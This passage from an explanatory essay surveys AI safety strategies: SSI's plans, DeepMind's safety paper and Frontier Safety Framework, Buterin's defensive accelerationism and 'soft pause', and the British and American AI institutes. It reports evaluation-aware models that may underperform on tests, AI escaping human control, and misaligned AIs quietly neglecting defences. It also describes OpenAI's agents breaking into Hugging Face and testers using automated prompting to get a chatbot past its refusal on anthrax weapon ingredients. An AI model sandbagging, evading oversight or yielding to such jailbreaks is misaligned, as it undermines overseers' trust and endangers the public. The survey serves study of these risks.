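### What SSI has done since

On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a large investment from the chip maker Nvidia. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much computing power within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). SSI still had no revenue. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested after receiving rare access to SSI's secret research, and that SSI had given no public demonstration in two years. In August, *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese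 technology outlet 机器之心, noted that the founders had published no research either.

That month Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company was about to launch its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports his claim and rumours that the model keeps learning after its training ends, which would match the quick student Sutskever had described. Sutskever himself said nothing. Globes also reports estimates that some investors were pressing him to show progress towards a product. In October, Singh was still quoting the promise of one goal and one product on SSI's website.

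A launch would not by itself show that SSI had abandoned the straight shot, because the product no longer has a clear finishing point. Releasing a model far short of superintelligence would break the original promise, but if SSI considered the model an early form of the learner, it could call the launch the start of the gradual release that Sutskever says was always part of the plan.

### DeepMind's five assumptions

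Google DeepMind sets out its premises more fully. Its April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, lists five:

1. Developers will keep building frontier AI in broadly the present way for some time, by training large models on a lot of data with a lot of computing power.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
3. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
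4. AI that automates research could speed up its own improvement.
5. General capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The fifth assumption, which the paper calls "approximate continuity", is that AI progresses gradually relative to its inputs, though not necessarily over time. Suppose AI takes one noticeable step each time the inputs double, the inputs double once a year, and a careful safety assessment takes two months. The developer then has ten months to spare at each step. If automated research makes the inputs double every month, progress is just as continuous, because AI still takes one step per doubling, but it takes two more steps by the time the developer finishes assessing the first. The fourth assumption can therefore remove the practical benefit of the fifth, and according to the paper, safety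 researchers may need AI's help to keep up.

The third assumption leads to what DeepMind calls an "anytime" approach, which favours safety measures that developers could quickly add to their existing training methods. If AGI arrived in the third year of a ten-year research programme, the programme would have nothing ready to install. The anytime approach avoids this problem, though its measures may not be as good as what ten years of work could have produced.

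The paper proposes two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Developers first try to train a model with good goals, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't assess alone. For example, one copy of a model might point out flaws in another copy's answer. In case this fails, developers also restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does.

Sutskever disagrees with the first of DeepMind's five assumptions. He told Patel that today's methods would go some distance and then "peter out", and that nobody yet knew how to build superintelligence, which he put five to twenty years away. If he is right, safety measures designed for today's training methods may not suit whatever replaces them, and the change of method might itself cause a jump in capability. If DeepMind is right, SSI's secret research has less to offer, and SSI has missed years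 in which it could have learned from users, as other companies did.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper does not state any condition under which the danger would be over. It plans for AI that can match about the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, but its second assumption is that AI will keep improving beyond that level. The paper also acknowledges that many research problems remain open.

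It also divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on technical answers to the first two. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly without any one of them being clearly at fault. This focus is reasonable for a technical paper, but structural risks are the most likely to last after engineers have learned to align their systems. People could accept the plan whether they expect aligned AI to end the danger or expect a permanent struggle between institutions.

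### Tests that come round again

DeepMind applies its step-by-step approach through its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates the first version to May 2024 and the fourth, version 3.1, to April 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on critical capability levels. Each is defined by the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way if nobody took precautions. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research that could weaken society's ability to manage AI. The newest version adds lower "tracked" levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes in an updated announcement as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

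The process runs as follows:

- DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against the levels before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers.
- It runs cheaper checks on later versions, and repeats the full assessment if a version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks.
- For each critical level it sets an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.
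- When a model crosses the threshold, DeepMind analyses the danger and draws up a response, which usually means stronger safeguards. It also supports the release of a model at a critical level with a safety case.

The alert threshold only works if progress is fairly continuous. If DeepMind could score a dangerous ability from 0 to 100, with a critical level of 80, and models never gained more than 10 points between assessments, an alert at 70 would always come in time. If models began gaining 20 points, DeepMind would have to move the alert to 60 or test twice as often, and the framework allows for both. With the alert still at 70, a model that jumped from 65 to 95 would pass both the alert and the critical level between two assessments. These numbers are invented, and real abilities don't fit so neatly on one scale.

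DeepMind's framework leaves gaps before a model's release that a company worried about a single fatal step would probably close. For misuse, it requires security against model theft, but it requires safeguards on the model's use only before external deployment, not before internal use or further development. For dangerous AI research abilities, it requires safeguards before both external deployment and high-risk internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this pre-release stage.

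DeepMind may also count rivals' models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If similar models are already available with few safeguards, it reasons, releasing one more adds little danger. That can be true of each release while the total danger stays high. This reasoning also works against a race to the top on safety, because a careless competitor makes it easier to justify lower standards. DeepMind says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

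### Gemini 4 Argon and the people who run the tests

AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold its latest large model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing capabilities of this kind safely required a gradual approach. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* reports that Google also gave the American government early access and planned to collect testers' comments before a wider release. Google initially restricted who could use Argon and how soon, but did not treat it as the last model that would need such care.

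Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, applies the framework's levels to the model and examines whether it recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. In his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the report is 217 pages long and approves of the detail, but complains that he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. He also finds that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessors, although the evidence on how much this affected the results was mixed. Repeating tests more often doesn't help much if models behave differently when they know they are being tested.

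In late August, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Quartz, said that Google would move 90 people who assess Gemini's risks from DeepMind to its lobbying and public policy division. Several of them worried about losing independence and access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said it would keep its access, computing power and staff numbers. Google said the move would give its safety teams more influence. The move may affect how willing the testers are to report that a profitable model is too dangerous, but it doesn't suggest that Google expects the testing to end.

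Recurring tests are only modest evidence that DeepMind expects to manage the danger indefinitely. Google sells AI in many products, and any company that regularly releases new models needs a procedure for checking them. DeepMind expects the framework to "evolve substantially" and sets no level or date at which the assessments would stop. This shows that it has planned for repeated assessments, but not that it has ruled out an end to them.

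### How much the change of mind proves

Sutskever's public commitment to a single release was as strong as anyone's in the industry, so his doubts are evidence against the assumption that a developer gains little from showing its work early. But he has not necessarily adopted OpenAI's view. He still wants the first real superintelligence to be aligned and hopes for a lasting equilibrium afterwards. Believing that one step matters most is consistent with wanting the public to see the smaller steps before it.

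Commercial pressure may also explain the change, since a company with no revenue and expensive plans has a strong incentive to release something. Sutskever gave long timelines as a practical reason to change course, and when Patel asked how SSI would make money, he said that the answer would reveal itself. He also said that he had refused an offer from Meta to buy the company, so he wasn't simply looking for the quickest return. But a founder who expected SSI to be worth far more later would also have refused.

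SSI's choice of what to show, and to whom, would be better evidence of Sutskever's aims than the interview. If he mainly wants people to understand how powerful AI is becoming, SSI could demonstrate its system to the public without selling it. Eight months after the interview, it had let Nvidia, an investor, see its research but had shown the public nothing. SSI may have had nothing impressive to show, but so far it has tried to convince only those who pay for its computers.

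## Defensive accelerationism: shifting the balance from attack to defence

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who gave money to MIRI in 2017, has proposed a strategy for advanced AI, though he has no AI company. It focuses mostly on what people build alongside AI, such as air filters, vaccines, secure phones and fact-checking tools. He calls it d/acc, or defensive accelerationism, but the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and revised it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025).

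Buterin is enthusiastic about technology. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, where the overall rise is much larger than the dips during the two world wars. He therefore has some sympathy for effective accelerationists, who want progress to go as fast as possible. But he doesn't trust the profit motive to choose the right technologies, and he dislikes safety plans that give a few people extreme power and hope they will use it wisely.

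### Why he wants defence to be easy

Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier to protect them. Buterin argues that when attack is easy, a society constantly risks catastrophe or permanent rule by somebody posing as everyone's protector, whereas easy defence lets it leave people alone. His example is Switzerland, which gives its cantons a great deal of power and decides major questions by referendum. He thinks it survived partly through clever politics and partly because mountains are hard to invade, and that the open Eurasian steppe had the opposite effect on government.

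Buterin sees the same pattern in everyday policy. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, officials have less reason to punish people for spreading a disease. He concludes that people should deliberately speed up protective technologies. Effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, already had a similar idea called differential technology development. Buterin puts more weight on democracy, so he rejects protection that depends on a central authority watching everyone.

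He divides defence into four kinds:

- Defence against large physical threats, such as war. Starlink, a satellite internet service, helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia invaded. Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so he values anything that lets people manage without them.
- Defence against microscopic threats, such as viruses. EPIWATCH analyses publicly available data to detect epidemics early.
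- Cyber defence, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is. Zupass lets people prove that they hold a conference ticket without revealing who they are, so organisers can keep outsiders out without collecting names.
- Information defence, where people disagree about who the attacker is. Community Notes, on the social network X, attaches corrections to posts. It favours notes that users from across the political spectrum approve of over notes that are merely popular.

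In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that anyone can neatly sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. He points out that countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and that a government can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear but thinks the distinction is still useful, as the idea of freedom is. His reply is reasonable for air filters but less reassuring for AI that finds software flaws, because attackers and defenders can use the same program.

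### A balance that somebody has to maintain

Most of the defences in Buterin's programme need regular upkeep, unlike the mountains that protect Switzerland. A vaccine may not work against next year's virus, and a secure phone needs updates. Buterin writes that one version of civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, and that the fix takes deliberate effort. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

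Buterin also has direct experience of this kind of upkeep. Ethereum runs on several competing programs, and a flaw in a dominant one could endanger the whole network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%. Buterin attributes this to coordinated effort within the Ethereum community, not to the market.

For most technologies, then, d/acc means managing risk indefinitely. Attackers and defenders both keep improving, and Buterin names no point at which the defenders can stop. A slight lead for defence still leaves a small risk each year, and those risks add up, so the lead has to grow, or at least become more secure, every year.

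Software may be an exception. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and its developer can find them before release once good automated checkers are freely available. He expects flaws to remain where people's intentions are hard to specify or security matters little, but not in the systems that keep people alive. Somebody would still have to check each new program, but this would be routine work.

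One reader of the 2023 essay objected that smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer all existed for years before people dealt with them, whereas a technology that quickly wiped out humanity would leave nobody to build the next version. Buterin shares some of this worry, since he treats superintelligent AI separately from other technologies.

### Why he expects humans and machines to merge

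Buterin regards AI as a new kind of mind that may overtake humanity, and he doubts that people can stay in charge of it for long. He calls the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where human crews command ships with very capable computers, "incredibly unstable", because civilisations that let their computers make the decisions would outperform those that didn't. He adds that the computers might talk their way out of human control. He suspects that most adults, if they were legally the slaves of an eight-year-old, could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

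Nielsen finds this plausible but incomplete. Chess computers are far stronger than any human player, but people still run the game and hold the world championship. Chess is an easy case, however, because its organisers can exclude computers without putting any country at a military disadvantage.

Buterin also considers two ways of arranging power among superintelligent AIs. The first is to let a single trusted body build one, perhaps for a pivotal act. He thinks this fails because nobody trusts any particular body with that much power. In nine small social media polls, he asked whether people would rather give one group a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everybody. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen notes that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money, so their distrust of monopolies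 isn't surprising.

The other arrangement is many AIs of similar strength that keep one another in check. Buterin doubts that this would last because of his experience with Ethereum, and fears that an AI able to improve itself would pull ahead of the rest.

He himself would prefer people to become part of the superintelligence. Developers would start with tools that people steer closely, such as an image editor in which the artist and the AI revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would later cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might upload their minds to computers. Sutskever reluctantly reached a similar conclusion two years later.

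In 2025 Buterin called this combination of humans and machines the "eventual endgame", so he has an end state in mind for superintelligence. He still held roughly this view in 2026, when he again mentioned uploading and merging as long-term possibilities in a statement on Ethereum and AI. ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* summarises the statement as a call to prioritise freedom and security.

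Merging with AI would narrow the gap between people and AI, but enhanced humans could still attack one another, with better weapons. Buterin calls uploading the ultimate physical defence because an uploaded person could keep backups. But anyone who broke into the computers could copy, alter or delete people, so cyber defence would have to continue even after his endgame.

### Making people pay for AI's damage

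Buterin found the most convincing objection to his first essay to be that there might not be enough time. Building defensive technology might be an excellent plan for the next fifty years, but some AI safety researchers expected AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. On that schedule, people would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. The 2025 essay therefore proposes two kinds of regulation, with the second to be held in reserve.

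The first is legal liability. Buterin worries that detailed rules become outdated. For example, SB-1047, a failed Californian bill, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Under liability law, a court can award damages regardless of how a model was built. Buterin would hold users liable because they decide what the AI does. He would also hold companies liable if they develop the AI or offer it as a service, because users may be too poor to pay.

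He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and data centres a reason to improve their security, but the incentive is limited by what the owner can lose. Suppose a laboratory worth $10 million has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting an AI cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the owner can lose only the $10 million laboratory, so the owner's expected loss is $10,000 a year. An owner who thought only about money would spend no more than that on prevention. Lawmakers could require insurance, but no insurer could cover the losses from a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

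Buterin also acknowledges that lawsuits largely can't reach armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

### The soft pause

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, which he calls a "soft pause". His scheme would not restrict developers until people saw warning signs, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would limit large training runs from the start.

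The authorisation would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into all new industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops or phones.
2. Once a week the hardware needs digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. If all three sign, every machine runs for another week.
4. If any of them refuses, all the machines stop.

The signatures would not be tied to particular devices, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising the rest. Buterin likes this because governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and they couldn't easily do so under this system. He also thinks having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the system to home computers.

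Under the signature rule, one body could stop the world's AI by mistake or to extract a concession, and all three would have to agree before it ran again. The rule itself does not limit the pause to two years.

The system would also have to be in place long before anyone needed it. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, every new chip requires signatures, and the old ones keep running. After three years, the old chips would still provide an eighth of the computing power, so withholding signatures could cut the total by at most 87.5%. The 90% target could be met only in the fourth year.

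More efficient algorithms would gradually undo the pause. Scher and colleagues assume for their treaty that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years, a tenth of the world's computing power could do 90% of the original work, and a hundredth could do 9%. This improvement would probably slow during the pause, but a 99% cut in computing power is clearly much safer than a 90% cut.

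Coinlive reports that one critic called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult in some way. Random inspections could check whether manufacturers had installed the chips, but they wouldn't stop a government from building its own hardware without them.

Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause "temporary stopgaps". He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, and his scheme deliberately exempts laptops. The pause therefore helps only if people use it to build lasting defences. He lists three ways an AI might take over: by hacking computers, by creating a plague, or by convincing people to trust it or to distrust each other. Before the pause ended, critical software would have to be much harder to break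 into, buildings would need clean air and early warning of infections, and people would need reliable help in judging what they read.

That is a lot of work for two years. Buterin argues that a year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a century of complacency, which seems more plausible for writing software than for refitting the world's buildings. The pause would also deprive defenders of most of their AI, even though he elsewhere counts on AI to build defences quickly. The best time to do the work is therefore before the pause, when the danger is least visible and money is probably hardest to raise.

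### Who pays for defence

Nielsen's main practical complaint is that the 2023 essay doesn't explain how safety would become profitable. Markets tend to provide too little safety because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He observes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines kept only a tiny part of the value they created, and thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

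Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, set up a programme called def/acc for founders working on defensive technology. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, promoted the programme when it broadcast an interview with Buterin. Such a programme can pay for products that someone will buy, such as security software for banks. It is less suited to early warning of epidemics, which benefits everybody whether they pay or not.

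Philanthropists can fill some of that gap. In 2021 Buterin unexpectedly made a fortune from the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. The money funded two new organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to India's Covid crisis, then turned to long-term medical research there. Balvi pays for ambitious projects against airborne disease, including ultraviolet light that disinfects air, cheap rapid tests and vaccines. It requires every project to be open source, so that others can inspect and copy the results. Buterin's essays list many of the recipients but not the amounts.

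The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, but this also covers health research, so the total doesn't show how much will go to defence.

Buterin has also tried to design a permanent source of money for such projects. Under quadratic funding, which Ethereum's supporters have tested in a programme called Gitcoin Grants, each project's target is

(√*c_1* + √*c_2* + … + √*c_n*)²,

where *c_1* to *c_n* are the contributions of its *n* supporters. A common fund pays the difference between the target and what they gave. If a hundred people give $1 each, the target is $10,000. If one person gives $100, it is only $100. The formula rewards wide support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest and that obscure software on which everyone depends may get nothing.

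Under his newer proposal, "deep funding", jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000, and hopes direct comparisons will produce more sensible answers. Jurors can judge only a small sample, so competing AI models supply the remaining answers, and the system favours the models whose answers best match the jurors'.

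A system for paying defenders year after year fits indefinite management better than a single large grant would. But it is weak evidence that Buterin expects the danger to last, because he was working on ways to fund Ethereum's shared software before he wrote about d/acc. Balvi's insistence on open source is also weak evidence, because it follows from Buterin's wish to spread power, which he would have whether or not the danger ended.

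### Whether the defenders would have good enough AI

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

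Buterin replies that the scenario gives enormous powers to the attacker and almost none to anybody else. People in the scenario have cured cancer and ageing by 2029, so he argues that they should also have far better protection against disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences in the airways could cut it 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He thinks a 10- to 20-fold cut would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

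Each measles patient infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a tenfold cut would not quite be enough, but an 18-fold cut would bring the number down to one or less. The larger difficulty is coverage. If a disease's normal reproduction number is *R*, and a share *f* of transmission would take place among people with all three protections, the new number is about

*R* × (1 − *f* + *f*/18).

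The protections have to cover about 71% of transmission to bring *R* below one for a disease that starts with an *R* of 3, and about 99% for one that starts at 15. An attacker would presumably choose a disease with an *R* closer to 15.

Buterin doesn't claim that humanity would win easily, and his estimates leave out mosquito-sized killer drones and "mirror life", organisms built from reversed versions of ordinary biological molecules. But he thinks a good chance of partially failing might be enough to deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose. For his defences to work, he says, Consensus-1 must not control all the local forces that provide physical security, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or dominate what people read and hear so thoroughly that nobody bothers to resist.

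To meet the last condition, he wants people's own devices to run AI that is loyal to them and warns them of attempts to manipulate them. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that in the scenario's worse ending nobody works out in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski adds that AI would invent the defences, so if all the best systems were misaligned and allied with one another, they could produce faulty defences or none at all.

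Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubted that they could do this unnoticed. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another fifty. If the experts found a good idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run plenty of impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it, and that people would never agree on whether the omission was sinister.

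They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson thought six months mattered less, because deploying large amounts of physical equipment takes years. He saw this as a reason to oppose merging all AGI projects into one, since even one laboratory that solved alignment might protect everyone else. Kokotajlo expected the extra work of aligning an AI to put such a laboratory more than three months behind.

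Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore opposes a race for dominance, supports slowing AI down, possibly through a treaty on advanced hardware, and wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. But in 2023 he described a balance among superintelligent AIs as inherently unstable. The two positions are compatible if the balance only has to last until people merge with AI. In that case, d/acc is a temporary way to manage superintelligence, with a deadline he can't predict.

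### What cyberattacks in 2026 showed

Events in 2026 supported both parts of Buterin's view of cybersecurity. He had warned that in the short term, an attacker with a better tool for finding flaws than anyone else's would do a lot of damage. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had the same AI available to check its own security, but evidently didn't use it in time. It later used teams of agents to find weaknesses in its own research systems, which is how Buterin expects defenders to win eventually.

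Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. If people discover ten serious flaws a month and the average user takes two months to install each fix, about twenty known flaws are open to attack at any time. If AI raises discovery to a hundred a month and users install fixes no faster, that number rises to two hundred. It falls again once the old flaws run out and developers catch new ones before release, so AI can make computers more dangerous for years before it makes them safer. Hospitals and power companies with old equipment would probably wait longest for the improvement.

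OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a few testers at first also shows a conflict between defence and decentralisation. Restricting access gives defenders time to prepare if they are among the testers, but it also lets one company decide whom to protect. Buterin wants flaw-finding tools to be open to every developer. Attackers could use open tools too, so openness works best after most of the important flaws are fixed.

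Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defenders will prepare in advance. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, he asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He argues that such an AI should have existed if defences naturally arrived before the harm.

### Technologies that nobody could defend against

Nielsen approves of d/acc if the world is fundamentally friendly, meaning that people can eventually find a defence against whatever they invent. He worries that it may not be, because there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world that contains such technologies vulnerable. Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection in such a world is for nobody to discover the recipes, and d/acc offers no way to ensure that.

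Buterin responds to people who fear a vulnerable world by proposing to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves. He warns that a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it for attack. Kokotajlo prefers defence where it is available, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't make everyone stab-proof. Buterin's defences against disease and hacking may well make many recipes for attack harmless. But they wouldn't prove that no dangerous recipe remains, and AI that speeds up science would find the remaining ones sooner. Open publication, which d/acc relies on to spread defences, would then spread those recipes too.

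## Government AI institutes: mandates to keep watch

Buterin wants defences to be ready before an attack, which requires finding out early what new AI systems can do. Since 2023 several governments have created institutes to do this. The British and American institutes can test a model but cannot forbid its release, and they have to start again whenever a company builds a new model.

### What the British institute is for

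In November 2023, during its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government turned a seven-month-old taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

The institute cannot complete this mission while AI keeps advancing, because nobody can count the surprises still to come. The founding paper also rules out the most obvious way of declaring success, since the institute's tests do not aim to designate any system as "safe". Staff who do not certify individual models as safe are unlikely to certify that AI in general has become safe. They may also avoid certifying models because the government would be blamed if a certified model then did harm.

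The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has the mission of equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This work may never be finished, since knowledge of this year's risks soon goes out of date when a new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. The mission is also more modest than in 2023, when the institute's task was to spare humanity from surprise. It now informs governments, which decide for themselves what to do.

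Neither mission includes a condition for closing the institute. In the founding paper, ministers promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. But a government could cut the money in a recession even if the danger hadn't fallen. Having to show this need also gives staff an interest in finding risks. Outsiders can't fully check what they find because, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

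### A new name and a new department

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that its work wouldn't change. The press release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

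Ten days later, Kyle wrote in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That isn't quite right, because the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs, privacy harms and discrimination among the things the institute would probably test for first.

The press release gave weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's concerns, all things people do with AI. It did not mention that people might lose control of AI, which had been one of four testing priorities in 2023. But Kyle raised this in Parliament, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute still studies it.

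The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the change as a government turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes the new mandate as broader. Both views have some basis, because the institute gained a crime team and closer ties with the military while leaving discrimination to other officials.

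The next change had even less to do with the danger from AI. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department that month. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services all moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. Ministers justified the transfer on grounds of growth, prosperity and better public services, and didn't claim that AI had become more or less dangerous.

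### How the watching works

In one test that The Star describes, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. In another, testers took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. By May 2026 the institute had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested.

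Its staff also measure what models can do without human help. Systems from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled person would usually need.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent models anyone can download performed about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model with a dangerous skill were released in January, the older figures would put that skill in downloadable models between July and November, and the newer ones between May and August. Repeating the measurement is useful because governments that relied on the 2025 figures would plan for too much time. The institute has begun to publish such findings in a Frontier AI Trends Report, whose first edition drew on two years of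 tests.

All this depends on companies voluntarily giving the testers access. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the institute's researchers do not learn how companies build and train their leading systems, which Anthropic hopes its embedded evaluators will see. The institute's researchers are also studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

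The UK government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. It announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities in the same press release as the institute's new name. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to support a planned biosecurity laboratory, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. A government that accepts help from companies whose products it tests may hesitate to publish results that embarrass them.

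When the testers find something alarming, British ministers can ask the company to act. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Eastern Eye, *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*). On 30 November Burnham offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation but did not require them to accept it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). On the same day Anthropic said it was delaying the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, a delay the government had no power to impose.

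The AI Security Institute is large by the standards of the field. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, employees earn at most £145,000, and many have turned down much higher pay from AI companies. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October budget package included a further £120 million for the institute, almost two years of its earlier funding.

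### A search for solutions

Most of this work informs governments about how dangerous AI is, but the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays researchers to make it less dangerous. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million, including contributions from new partners. The average is at most £450,000 per project, and less if some of the money is for later rounds.

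The project is more than a token effort. An earlier grant scheme for making society resilient to AI, announced in 2024, offered up to £200,000 per applicant and made 20 awards. If every award stayed within that limit, the scheme cost at most about £4 million. Judging by these two schemes, the institute has spent much more on trying to solve the problem than on helping society live with it.

If alignment research succeeded completely, it could end the danger from AI that pursues the wrong goals. OpenAI's Superalignment team once hoped to achieve this by 2027, but the British institute sets no date and does not say which tests it would stop if researchers succeeded. It would still have to test for misuse, which alignment does not prevent. The institute also studies how to control systems that remain "somewhat misaligned", which suggests it is not confident that alignment will be solved soon.

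The search for solutions therefore fits temporary management better than the rest of the institute's work does, but only slightly.

### The American centre, the accord and the Force

The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within its National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

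In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a break with regulation. The centre would be AI companies' main government contact for voluntary testing, and would concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems. Testing continued under the new name, and that September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

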